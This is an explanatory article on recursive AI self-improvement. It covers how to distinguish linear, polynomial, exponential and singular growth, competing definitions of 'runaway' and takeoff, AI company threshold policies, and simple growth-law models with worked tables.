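# How to tell whether AI self-improvement is running away: linear, polynomial, exponential and faster growth

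## The self-improvement argument and the shapes that growth can take

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones in turn, until machine intelligence is far above the human level. The process would be driven by a feedback loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement, in which AI contributes to the research that produces more capable AI. Some writers use this term only for full automation. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by the AI company Anthropic, reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds "We are not there yet". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies it to any division of labor from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, including loops that only speed research up somewhat and loops that eventually die out.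 The broader definition is more useful because it leaves open whether the loop explodes.

In that wide sense, the loop already exists. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. People disagree about how strong the loop can get and what kind of growth it would produce.

### Good's argument, and what it leaves out

The classic case for an explosion comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected "ultraintelligent" machines to design all the machines that came after them. The reasoning runs like this:

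1. Suppose that people build a machine that far outdoes every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine can design better machines than any human can. Since humans designed it, it can design something better than itself.
4. Its successor is in the same position, and so is the successor's successor.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, his text only implies the fourth step of the argument. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) wrote that step out in *The Singularity* and found that the whole argument depends on the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which he called the proportionality thesis.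 Good's premises don't establish this, because they state that each machine can build a better one but not how much better it must be.

In an example from Chalmers, beyond some point a 10% gain in intelligence might make possible only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, halving each time. Each machine would still be better than its maker, as Good said it would be, but even over endless generations the gains would compound to only about 21%, so there would be no explosion. With a steady 10% gain per generation, the machine would be nearly eleven times as capable as the first after twenty-five generations, and more than a hundred times as capable after fifty.

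Chalmers notes that the thesis might also fail if intelligence has an upper limit, or if more intelligent systems aren't better designers. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) respond to Good that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop runs short of an essential input such as human labour, computing power or data.

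Good also doesn't say how long each step takes. Chalmers notes that adding "soon after" to the conclusion requires the further premise that the later machines will run on hardware much faster than our own. In the steady 10% case, twenty-five generations take 25 years if each takes one year, and 250 years if each takes ten.

A case in physics from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) shows clearly how much this can matter. Yudkowsky, among the best-known proponents of the explosion thesis, offers it as a simple process to start from, not as an argument by analogy. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first human-made critical fission reaction. Each neutron in their pile of uranium and graphite led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones. A small share of those neutrons emerged late, from the further breakdown of short-lived fission products, and without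 them the reaction would have died away. So the neutron level doubled only every two minutes, and the team shut the pile down after twenty-eight. If the neutrons that emerge at once had supplied the same factor of 1.0006 by themselves, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The fourteen doublings that took twenty-eight minutes would then have taken about a second and a half, with the same gain per generation.

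### Five shapes of growth

Plotting a measure of how good an AI system is over time gives a curve that shows how much the system improves and how soon. The argument about an intelligence explosion is largely about which kind of curve this would be.

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Polynomial growth follows a fixed power of time, such as the square or the cube, and linear growth is the case where the power is one. With the square, the amount added each year keeps rising, but it shrinks as a percentage of the existing total. Exponential growth multiplies the total by the same factor every year, so the percentage increase stays constant. In super-exponential growth, the percentage increase rises without limit, so the total eventually overtakes every exponential. Singular growth is the extreme form, in which the total passes every finite level before some fixed date.

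The table follows one example of each, with *t* for the number of years elapsed. All of them start at 1.

| Shape | Formula | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + *t* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Polynomial (quadratic) | (1 + *t*)² | 1 | 4 | 9 | 36 | 121 |
| Exponential | 2^*t* | 1 | 2 | 4 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Super-exponential, not singular | 2^(*t*²/10) | 1 | 1.07 | 1.32 | 5.66 | 1,024 |
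| Singular | 10/(10 − *t*) | 1 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 2 | no finite value |

These examples were chosen to show that the shape of a quantity's growth describes how it grows over time and is a poor guide to how large it is today. At year 5 the singular quantity is the lowest of the five and the quadratic one is the highest, ahead of the exponential. Ranking the curves by their level at that point would give almost the reverse of their eventual order. The singular quantity reaches 10 only at year 9, then 100 about eleven months later, and 1,000 about a month after that. The exponential and super-exponential quantities are equal at year 10, but by year 20 the exponential one is about a million and the super-exponential one is about a trillion.

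The last two rows are easy to confuse because the percentage growth rate rises in both. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continued for a year, the measure would be roughly 300 times higher. This growth is super-exponential and would be alarming, but the measure would still be finite on any future date.

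*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says it is doubtful that anyone working in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. A singular curve, like an exponential one, can describe a period of growth well and then stop applying when a resource runs out. Exponentials often turn out to be the early part of an S-curve, which rises and then levels off. Anthropic acknowledges that its own upward trends may do the same, though it thinks a stall is unlikely. Chalmers distinguishes a loose use of "singularity", for technological change so rapid that its consequences become unpredictable, from a strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. "Singular growth" has only the strict, mathematical meaning, and the term applies to the curve.

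### Speed, growth rate and doubling time

"AI progress is accelerating" can mean that its speed, the absolute amount added per year, is rising, or that its growth rate, the amount added as a proportion of what was there at the start of the year, is rising. In the quadratic row, only the speed rises. The quantity gains 3 in its first year, 5 in its second and 21 in its tenth, while its growth rate falls from 300% to 125% and then to 21% by the tenth year. The exponential quantity adds 1 in its first year and 512 in its tenth, and its growth rate stays at 100% a year.

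Much of the technical literature judges self-improvement by its growth rate. Cunningham and colleagues classify growth by whether its rate rises or falls as technology improves, with outside inputs such as labour held fixed. If the rate falls, growth is slower than exponential and the process is "fizzling out". If the rate rises, growth is faster than exponential and the process accelerates on its own. They call exponential growth, the boundary between the two, a knife-edge because any slight change in the strength of the feedback makes growth slower or faster than exponential.

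Growth can also be expressed as a doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to become twice as large. For modest growth rates, this is roughly 70 divided by the yearly percentage, so a quantity growing 10% a year doubles about every seven years. The shapes in the table are easier to tell apart by their doubling times than by their levels. The linear quantity takes one year to double, then two, then four, while the exponential one takes a year every time. The singular quantity takes five years to double, then two and a half, then one and a quarter, and the endless series adds up to ten years, so the curve cannot continue past that point. The doubling times of the non-singular super-exponential quantity also shrink (about 3.2 years, then 1.3, then 1.0, then 0.8), but too slowly for their total to stay finite. A report of ever shorter doubling times is therefore evidence of growth faster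 than exponential, at least while the trend lasts, but not yet evidence of a singularity.

None of this fits the everyday use of "exponential", which means roughly "fast" or "a lot". Merriam-Webster's *Can 'Exponential' Mean 'Lots'?* collects complaints about this use from mathematically minded people, including Manil Suri's in the *New York Times* in 2019 about tasks that become "exponentially more difficult". Merriam-Webster accepts the everyday sense anyway, because it records how people use words, and people use this one for any extremely rapid increase.

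Using "exponential" to mean "very fast" does little harm in conversation, but it does a good deal in an argument about runaway AI, because exponential growth in the strict sense can be slow. Savings that earn 1% a year grow exponentially and take about seventy years to double. If AI capability is growing exponentially in this sense, it is growing at a constant percentage rate. A listener who has the everyday sense in mind will hear a warning of an explosion, when the speaker may have meant that the trend is holding steady.

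### Why the shape matters for takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. One way to describe a takeoff is by its length. According to AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. But length leaves out the shape of the growth, and a forecaster can predict a slow takeoff while still expecting the most explosive curve in the table. The explainer site AISafety.info cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who predicts a "slow takeoff" that results in hyperbolic growth, the best-known kind of singular growth.

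Yudkowsky made the shape of growth central to the dispute by asking what return a system gets when it reinvests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. If returns are poor, the result is a "fizzle", in which the improvements dwindle and life continues mostly as before. If they resemble the returns the world economy has had from its own discoveries, the result is "combustion", in which economic growth shifts gradually from its present exponential to a steeper one. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who has predicted that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. Yudkowsky grants that combustion would leave people some chance to react. The third outcome is an explosion, in which a system reinvests its gains so quickly that it pulls far ahead before anyone has built a new chip factory. It matters which outcome the evidence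 favours because advice that suits one could be useless or harmful in another.

The speed of growth can be a concern even if its shape doesn't change. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers a case where AI moves research along the path it would have taken anyway, but ten times faster. The curve would keep its shape, but every year would bring a decade's worth of progress. Safety research, company deliberation and public understanding would all have to keep up.

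Anyone judging whether self-improvement is running away therefore has to decide first what "runaway" means, because a rising growth rate and growth towards infinity are different claims that need different evidence. The next step is to write down a growth law, an equation that relates the speed of improvement to the level already reached. The same progress may look linear in one unit and exponential in another, so the scale needs checking too. The time each round of improvement takes also needs checking, because simple equations ignore it and Fermi's pile shows that it can greatly change the outcome. After that come the measurements: estimates of how strong the feedback is, and the speed-up that laboratories and outside evaluators observe. Only then can one use the growth law to draw conclusions about takeoff, including how much warning people would get.

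## Deciding what "runaway" has to mean

Researchers have no agreed definition of runaway self-improvement, or of more technical terms such as "recursive self-improvement". In a 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the economists Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill write that everyone uses "recursive self-improvement" for some feedback in which AI models' capabilities affect how the models improve. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk apply the term to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, and Anthropic reserves it for full autonomy. Cunningham and Whitfill stopped using the term in a technical sense.

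Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected the terms writers since Good have used for the process and its outcomes, and found that most never caught on beyond the publication that coined them. Some of the definitions describe who does the research, some the shape of the growth curve, and some how fast things happen.

### Feedback and automation

The weakest definition of "runaway" counts any feedback from AI to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues define a feedback loop as a system whose outputs today become its inputs tomorrow, and add that most technologies arguably have one. Engineers have long used computers to design faster computers, for example. A definition this broad can mark out a subject for study, but it doesn't show whether the process is running away.

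Full automation is a much stricter standard. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, distinguishes a "maximalist" version of recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" version, in which AI companies' productivity rises at a compounding rate. The prosaic version doesn't require autonomous AI. Anthropic describes a future in which people still choose research directions and judge the results, while a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

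"Fully automated" can mean several things. Cunningham quotes three milestones from Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher. A field reaches "adequacy" when AI systems can just barely keep it going without people. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI systems would slow the work more than removing the people would, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed the work up. An AI laboratory at bare adequacy could be fully automated, but it would progress more slowly without its human staff.

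Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a more demanding definition in a 2025 study of software-driven explosions. It requires that AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which amounts to 900 times as much thinking per researcher replaced. This definition includes a huge increase in research labour, whereas anyone who uses Cotra's "adequacy" and expects such an increase has to argue for it separately. Two people can therefore agree that research will be "fully automated" in 2028 but expect very different amounts of research labour that year.

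Cunningham and colleagues set their threshold between these two. They call research automatable when AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. They note that a company might still keep its researchers, because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly.

Some writers define recursive self-improvement more narrowly, by what the AI works on. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, objects to applying the term to automated research. When Yudkowsky discussed it in 2008, he meant a single running AI that improves itself by rewriting the algorithm it thinks with. *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* calls this the "hard" kind and the replacement of human researchers with AI ones the "easy" kind. The hard kind could be faster, since a system that edits itself while running might not have to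 wait for its successor to finish training. But its progress can also level off if each rewrite brings a smaller gain, as with Chalmers's machines, whose gains keep halving.

### Shape

A definition of "runaway" based on the growth curve needs a threshold. In one online discussion of self-improvement, a commenter proposed that regulators worried about a fast takeoff should restrict processes that improve faster than linearly. The commenter reasoned that a process will level off or, at best, improve at a steady pace unless its gains feed back into the system's intelligence, so faster growth would be a sign of that feedback.

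A savings account shows the problem with drawing the line at faster-than-linear growth. The computer scientist Ed Felten wrote in 2018 on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, that an account paying 1% interest grows exponentially, yet its owner will never experience a "wealth explosion". With compound interest, a $1,000 deposit grows to $1,104.62 after ten years. If the bank paid interest only on the original deposit, growth would be linear and the balance would be $1,100. The proposed rule would restrict the compounding account but not the other, over a difference of $4.62. Moving the line to exponential growth wouldn't help, because Felten's account grows exponentially.

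A stricter test is self-sustaining acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues' term for a growth rate that rises with the level of technology while outside inputs stay fixed. In a growth law, this corresponds to a growth exponent above 1. The account fails this test because it pays 1% whether it holds a thousand dollars or a million. The test holds outside inputs fixed because progress can speed up for ordinary reasons. A laboratory that doubles its staff and chips every year may well accelerate with no help from AI, much as a saver can make a low-interest account grow quickly by depositing more each month.

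The strictest test is singular growth, which reaches infinity in finite time. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this, although Good did not mention infinity in his original argument. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones earlier called singular growth a "Type II" growth explosion and used "Type I" for super-exponential growth that stays finite.

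Felten's own argument overlooks the Type I case. He had argued the day before that the growth rate won't become infinite, treated faster-than-exponential growth as ruled out, and took plain exponential growth as the obvious hypothesis. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls Type I growth important but neglected. Felten's savings account example is a good objection to anyone who infers an explosion from exponential growth, but it doesn't address Type I growth.

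Some definitions of an explosion set a level of intelligence to be reached, without specifying a growth curve. Chalmers's argument ends in what he called AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Linear growth would eventually reach that level if nothing stopped it.

### Speed

People outside the field who worry about runaway AI are probably concerned more with how much will happen before anyone can react than with the shape of a curve. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill gave the definition closest to this worry in 2025, when they described a software intelligence explosion as multiple years of AI progress compressed into a single year by software advances alone. This definition compares progress with an earlier pace, so it means little without specified baseline years. For example, making ten years of progress at the 1990s pace during 2027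 would be a modest achievement.

Takeoff definitions are mostly about speed as well, but they measure it in different ways. Bostrom's slow, moderate and fast takeoffs differ only in length. Christiano's definition, from 2018, uses the world economy. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. (Read literally, "otherwise" includes a world where neither doubling ever happens. The definition takes for granted that there will be a takeoff.)

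Christiano's "slow" takeoff is very fast by ordinary standards, since doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year. In 2021, the economist William Nordhaus defined the Singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year, a rate that doubles output in 3.8 years. If the world economy grew at 20% for four years, it would meet both Nordhaus's definition of the Singularity and Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff.

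"Explosive growth" is just as ambiguous. In 2021 Davidson used it to mean world output growing by more than 30% a year, but in a 2026 paper with three co-authors he used it to mean super-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises. An economy growing at a steady 35% a year would be explosive only by the 2021 definition, and one whose growth rate had begun a self-reinforcing climb from 3% to 4% would be explosive only by the 2026 definition.

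Textbooks sometimes link the speed of takeoff to the shape of its growth curve. *Takeoff*, a chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, describes slow takeoff as lasting months or years, typically with linear or exponential growth, and fast takeoff as lasting days or hours, with super-exponential or hyperbolic growth. The link is natural but not necessary. Exponential growth can be fast, since a system that doubled in capability every day would be a billion times more capable in thirty days. Christiano expects a slow takeoff with hyperbolic growth. The chapter does separate speed from continuity, meaning whether progress is smooth or comes in surprising jumps.

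### Three savings accounts

Adding two accounts to Felten's example shows how much these definitions differ. All three start with $1,000. Felten's pays a fixed 1% a year. The second pays a fixed 10.46%, so it earns in one year what Felten's earns in ten. The third starts at 1%, but its rate rises in proportion to the balance, to 2% at $2,000 and 10% at $10,000. If the bank compounds interest continuously, the third account takes fifty years to reach $2,000 and ninety to reach $10,000, and it grows past any finite sum before year 100.

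| Test | Fixed 1% | Fixed 10.46% | Rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output feeds back as input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grows with nobody paying in | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grows faster than linearly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Growth rate rises with the balance | No | No | Yes |
| Passes every finite sum by a fixed date | No | No | Yes |
| Packs ten years of growth at 1% into one year | No | Yes | Only from about year 90 |
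| Balance after 50 years | $1,645 | About $145,000 | $2,000 |

The account paying 10.46% fits a decade of growth into every year, yet its growth rate stays constant. The rising-rate account meets the most extreme definition of an explosion from the day it opens, but its owner would hardly notice for most of a lifetime. A depositor retiring in fifty years would do better with the fixed 10.46%, while the rising rate is the greater threat to a bank that wants to survive the century.

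Autonomy is independent of both. All three accounts grow without help, including the one that takes seventy years to double. In AI research, a laboratory at Cotra's bare adequacy would be fully autonomous but slow, while in Anthropic's scenario, where people direct huge amounts of automated work, research would be fast without being fully autonomous. Showing that AI can run research without people and showing that the research is accelerating therefore require separate evidence.

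### The thresholds in company policies

AI companies have had to choose among these meanings because their safety policies attach consequences to them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, contains a threshold for automated research that the company can meet in either of two ways. The first concerns autonomy: Anthropic's models would have to be able to substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of competitive.

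The other way is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress in overall AI capabilities at double the normal rate. Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must look likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

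Anthropic explains "double" the rate of progress as two years of baseline progress in one year. In its example, a year of baseline progress combines a threefold increase in computing power with a threefold improvement in algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold gain. Double the rate is then an 81-fold gain in a year (nine times nine), and reading it as 18-fold would set the bar far too low. An earlier version of the policy described compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one. Readers pointed out that this could also mean doubling researchers' productivity, and in April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it did not. The two differ because doubling the research input doesn't necessarily double progress.

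An 81-fold gain every year is still exponential growth, so the doubling alone doesn't determine the shape of the growth curve. The policy addresses shape only by requiring that the trend look likely to accelerate further. It also allows inputs to grow, since its example includes a threefold increase in computing power. Anthropic could therefore meet its threshold without self-sustaining acceleration, if progress would slow once the supply of new chips stopped growing.

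On November 10, 2026, in an amendment to the filing for its planned public offering, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this statement with the company's other documents. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had written only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The day before the amendment, in the system card for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, it wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that the system card and the amendment can both be right, because the card is about a single model and the amendment is about the direction of the company's research.

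The word "expect" in the policy makes this possible. The wording is reasonable because a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research behind it is over, so a company that waited for the trend would always decide late. The drawback is that outsiders have little to check, because the filing doesn't identify the future models or give the amount or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

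People who have data and apply the same wording can still disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed that threshold by July 15. METR calculated that figures in the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not yet been crossed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's wider assessment of Anthropic and concluded in early November that it had. A company can use the threshold to decide when to act, but nothing about the growth curve changes at two, so it would be odd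 to treat 1.97 and 2.03 as different states of the world.

OpenAI sets a much higher threshold. Its *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) has two levels of concern, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches Critical must also have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy it. For self-improvement, a model can reach Critical by being a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or by producing a generation's worth of improvement five times as fast, sustained for several months.

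If both companies started from Anthropic's ninefold yearly baseline, twice the pace would mean an 81-fold gain in a year, and five times the pace, kept up for a year, would mean a gain of about 59,000-fold (nine to the fifth power). So a laboratory could pass Anthropic's mark for dramatic acceleration and still be far below OpenAI's Critical level.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this is too late to be useful and that nobody could measure it. OpenAI gives no working definition of a generational improvement, no way to compare one release with another, and no length for "several months". The paper proposes instead a halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, as judged by an independent body. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. This would be far easier to check, but it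 sets a threshold on the level of capability instead of the speed of improvement, so a model could cross it even if progress were slow and steady. Crossing it may be an acceptable reason to stop early, but it would be weak evidence that improvement had run away.

### What a claimant has to state

Most of these disagreements would shrink if people who claim that AI is or isn't running away stated which quantity is growing, which inputs they hold fixed, what period they mean, and what threshold they use.

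Whether growth counts as runaway can depend entirely on which quantity is measured. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which affect the economy. The narrow ones might accelerate alone, since computers are already better than people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. Algorithmic efficiency would then show runaway growth while world output showed nothing unusual, and both measurements would be correct. Felten makes a similar point about computing power, which grew by about 60% a year for decades, a roughly ten-billion-fold improvement. Its effect on society was far more gradual, he argues, because people value computing for what it helps them do, and additional computing power brings sharply diminishing returns in outcomes such as better health.

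Arguments about a software intelligence explosion also differ in which inputs can grow. Many assume a fixed stock of chips. Others allow AI to earn money that buys more chips, which train better AI. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop already operates inside AI companies, though they expect such economic loops to be slower. A sceptic who thinks software research would stall without new hardware may still accept that an explosion including hardware is possible, so it helps to establish first which kind is under discussion.

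The period matters because a self-sustaining acceleration need not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of model training it is good at and is then held back by the parts it isn't good at. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip is 50% efficient, its efficiency can at most double. A few months of rising growth rates could be the start of an explosion or one of these spurts, and OpenAI's "several months" might not be long enough to tell which.

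The threshold has to suit the kind of claim. A claim about speed needs a number and a baseline, such as twice the fastest pace seen over three generations of models without AI's help. A claim about shape needs a condition on the growth rate, and a claim about autonomy needs a list of the work people no longer need to do. A complete claim about shape might be that, with staff and computing power held at their December 2026 level, a company's algorithmic efficiency will grow by a larger percentage in each of the next three years than in the year before. Someone who also expected a decade of progress in one of those years would have to add that as a claim about speed and specify which past decade is the baseline.

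## Writing down the growth law

Writing down a growth law lets people calculate the shape of the curve, and two people who expect different shapes can find the number they disagree about.

### Roth's toy model

One of the simplest growth laws comes from Aaron Roth's *Takeoff Speed* (2018), a blog post by a computer scientist who wanted to see what the story of an exponential explosion takes for granted. Roth assumes that an AI system does research at a speed proportional to its intelligence, and that its intelligence depends on all the research done so far. With *I* for intelligence and *R* for accumulated research, this becomes:

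speed at which *R* grows = *I*, where *I* = *f*(*R*)

The growth then depends on the function *f*. If *f*(*x*) = *x*, twice the research makes the system twice as intelligent. Roth compares this to pumping water from a well, where twice the work brings up twice the water. If *f* raises *x* to a power between 0 and 1, research has diminishing returns. With the square root, for example, a system needs four times the research to become twice as intelligent. Returns diminish even faster if *f* is the logarithm, because the amount of research must be squared to double the system's intelligence.

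Diminishing returns alone don't determine whether self-improvement runs away, because a more intelligent system also does research faster. The table shows how the two effects balance. Research starts at 1 in every row except the last, where it starts at 2 because the logarithm of 1 is zero and a system starting there would never improve.

| *f*(*x*) | Research needed to double intelligence | Intelligence at time *t* | Value at *t* = 1,000 |
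|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 2 times as much | e^*t* | about 10^434 |
| *x*^(2/3) | 2.8 times as much | (1 + *t*/3)² | about 112,000 |
| *x*^(1/2) | 4 times as much | 1 + *t*/2 | 501 |
| *x*^(1/3) | 8 times as much | √(1 + 2*t*/3) | about 26 |
| log *x* | the square of the amount so far | slightly faster than log *t* | about 9 |

Only the first row gives exponential growth. With the power 2/3, intelligence grows with the square of time, with 1/2 it grows in a straight line, and with 1/3 it gains less and less each year. In the logarithmic case, Roth found that intelligence was still below 17 after a million units of time. Reaching 30 would take about 370 billion units.

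The same thing happens for every power below 1. If the power is 1 − ε, with ε positive, research grows at the speed *R*^(1 − ε), so *R*^ε rises at the constant rate ε. Starting from *R* = 1, this gives *R*^ε = 1 + ε*t*, or *R* = (1 + ε*t*)^(1/ε). This is a fixed power of a linear function of time, so growth is polynomial. Roth concluded that growth would be exponential only if designing intelligence were a rare kind of task with no diminishing returns, and thought this unlikely.

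The mathematics is right, but it describes the distant future and is a poor guide to any particular stretch of growth. A power of 0.99, for example, has diminishing returns and so gives polynomial growth. Intelligence still rises a million-fold in 15.0 units of time, compared with 13.8 under exact proportionality, so knowing that the curve was a polynomial would not reassure anyone living through it.

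Roth's postscript covers powers above 1, where growth reaches infinity in a finite time. With a power of 1.01, research becomes infinite at time 100. Exponential growth is therefore a boundary case in this model, since it requires a power of exactly 1. Someone who thinks exact proportionality is improbable has a reason to doubt exponential growth, but still has to say whether the power is above or below 1.

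### Whether research gains add or multiply

In a reply to Roth's post, Paul Christiano objected to treating proportional returns as the optimistic extreme. He thought it more natural, and more common in practice, for each clever trick to make a system 10% more efficient than to add a fixed amount of efficiency.

Taken literally, this changes Roth's result completely. If a fixed amount of research always buys another 10%, intelligence is 1.1^*R*, and the model reaches infinity after about 10.5 units of time. What matters is how quickly the tricks get harder to find:

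- If each 10% improvement costs 10% more research than the one before, intelligence stays roughly proportional to accumulated research and growth is exponential.
- If each costs 5% more, intelligence rises with nearly the square of research and growth is singular.
- If each costs 21% more, intelligence rises with the square root of research and growth is linear.

So a person can believe that research gains multiply and that ideas get harder to find, and still not know which shape to expect.

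Christiano's evidence came from semiconductors, where output and research spending have both grown exponentially, but output has grown faster. In Roth's model, that means a power above 1. Roth accepted that proportional returns are more plausible if breakthroughs multiply, and called this "a simple point that I hadn't thought about".

The wider economy provides evidence on the other side. Philippon (2022) found in *Additive Growth* that total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, has grown linearly across countries and periods. If productivity rises by a constant amount each year while research effort increases, returns to research are falling steeply. But this measure averages over every industry, including many that research hardly affects, so it is a weak guide to software efficiency.

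Chalmers's proportionality thesis is the philosophical version of proportional returns, which puts it exactly on Roth's boundary.

### The general power law

Most later work leaves out the separate variable for research and relates the speed of improvement directly to the capability measure *A*:

speed of improvement = *k* × *A*^*q*

The growth exponent *q* sets how strongly capability feeds back into its own improvement, and *k* sets the overall pace. When *q* is 0, the speed never changes. When *q* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the speed, and when *q* is 2, doubling *A* quadruples it. Roth's examples fit this law, with powers of 2/3, 1/2 and 1/3 corresponding to growth exponents for intelligence of 1/2, 0 and −1. A Roth power of 1 gives a growth exponent of 1, and a higher power gives a higher exponent.

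Solving the equation uses the same step as before. For any *q* except 1, the quantity *A*^(1 − *q*) changes at a steady pace, so if *A* starts at 1:

*A* = (1 + (1 − *q*)*kt*)^(1/(1 − *q*))

When *q* is below 1, the bracket grows steadily and *A* grows as a fixed power of time. When *q* is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero at time 1/((*q* − 1)*k*), and because the power outside the bracket is negative, *A* becomes infinite at that moment. When *q* is exactly 1, the solution is e^(*kt*), which is exponential growth.

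The next table gives the time each system takes to reach two levels of *A* when *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 1 per year. All five start out improving at the same speed.

| *q* | Shape | 100-fold | Million-fold | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 99 years | 999,999 years | never |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 18 years | 1,998 years | never |
| 1 | Exponential | 4.6 years | 13.8 years | never |
| 1.5 | Singular | 1.8 years | 1.998 years | 2 years |
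| 2 | Singular | 0.99 years | 0.999999 years | 1 year |

The exponent's effect is modest at first but becomes enormous as the system grows. With *q* = 2, a system would go from 100-fold to million-fold growth in less than four days and reach infinity about half a minute later. With *q* = 0.5, going from 100-fold to million-fold growth would take nearly two thousand years.

These comparisons hold *k* constant, but real systems can have different values of *k*. Doubling *k* halves all the times in the table. A quadratic system with *q* = 0.5 and *k* = 20 grows 100-fold in eleven months, while an exponential system with *k* = 0.1, which grows about 10% a year, takes 46 years. The quadratic system also reaches million-fold growth sooner, in 100 years compared with 138. The exponential system catches up only in year 146, when both have grown about two-million-fold. If the quadratic system had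 a larger *k*, it would stay ahead for longer, so for any finite range of capability, some polynomial crosses it faster than a given exponential.

Growth with a high *q* can also be slow at first. The savings account whose interest rate rises with its balance obeys this law with *q* = 2 and *k* = 0.01, so it heads for infinity but takes fifty years to double. Predicting dates therefore requires *k* as well as *q*, and fast progress may be due to a large *k*, whatever the value of *q*.

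No real system will follow an exact power law, but some irregularity need not change the verdict. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) derives limits that need only an inequality. If the speed of improvement is always at least *a* × *A*^*p*, with *p* above 1, then capability *A*, starting at 1, becomes infinite no later than time 1/(*a*(*p* − 1)). With *a* = 0.5 per year and *p* = 1.2, that is ten years. If the speed is always at most *a* × *A*^*p*, with *p* at 1 or less, capability stays finite at every date. The inequality has to hold at every level of capability the system will pass through, but measurements cover only the levels it has already reached.

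### Where the exponent comes from

A power law with a free exponent is a way of describing feedback, not an explanation of it. To get the exponent from something measurable, most recent studies start from a law of research that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

speed of improvement = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. The number λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. At λ = 0.5, a laboratory has to quadruple its staff to double its output, because people repeat each other's work and spend time coordinating. The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate the same staff can achieve.

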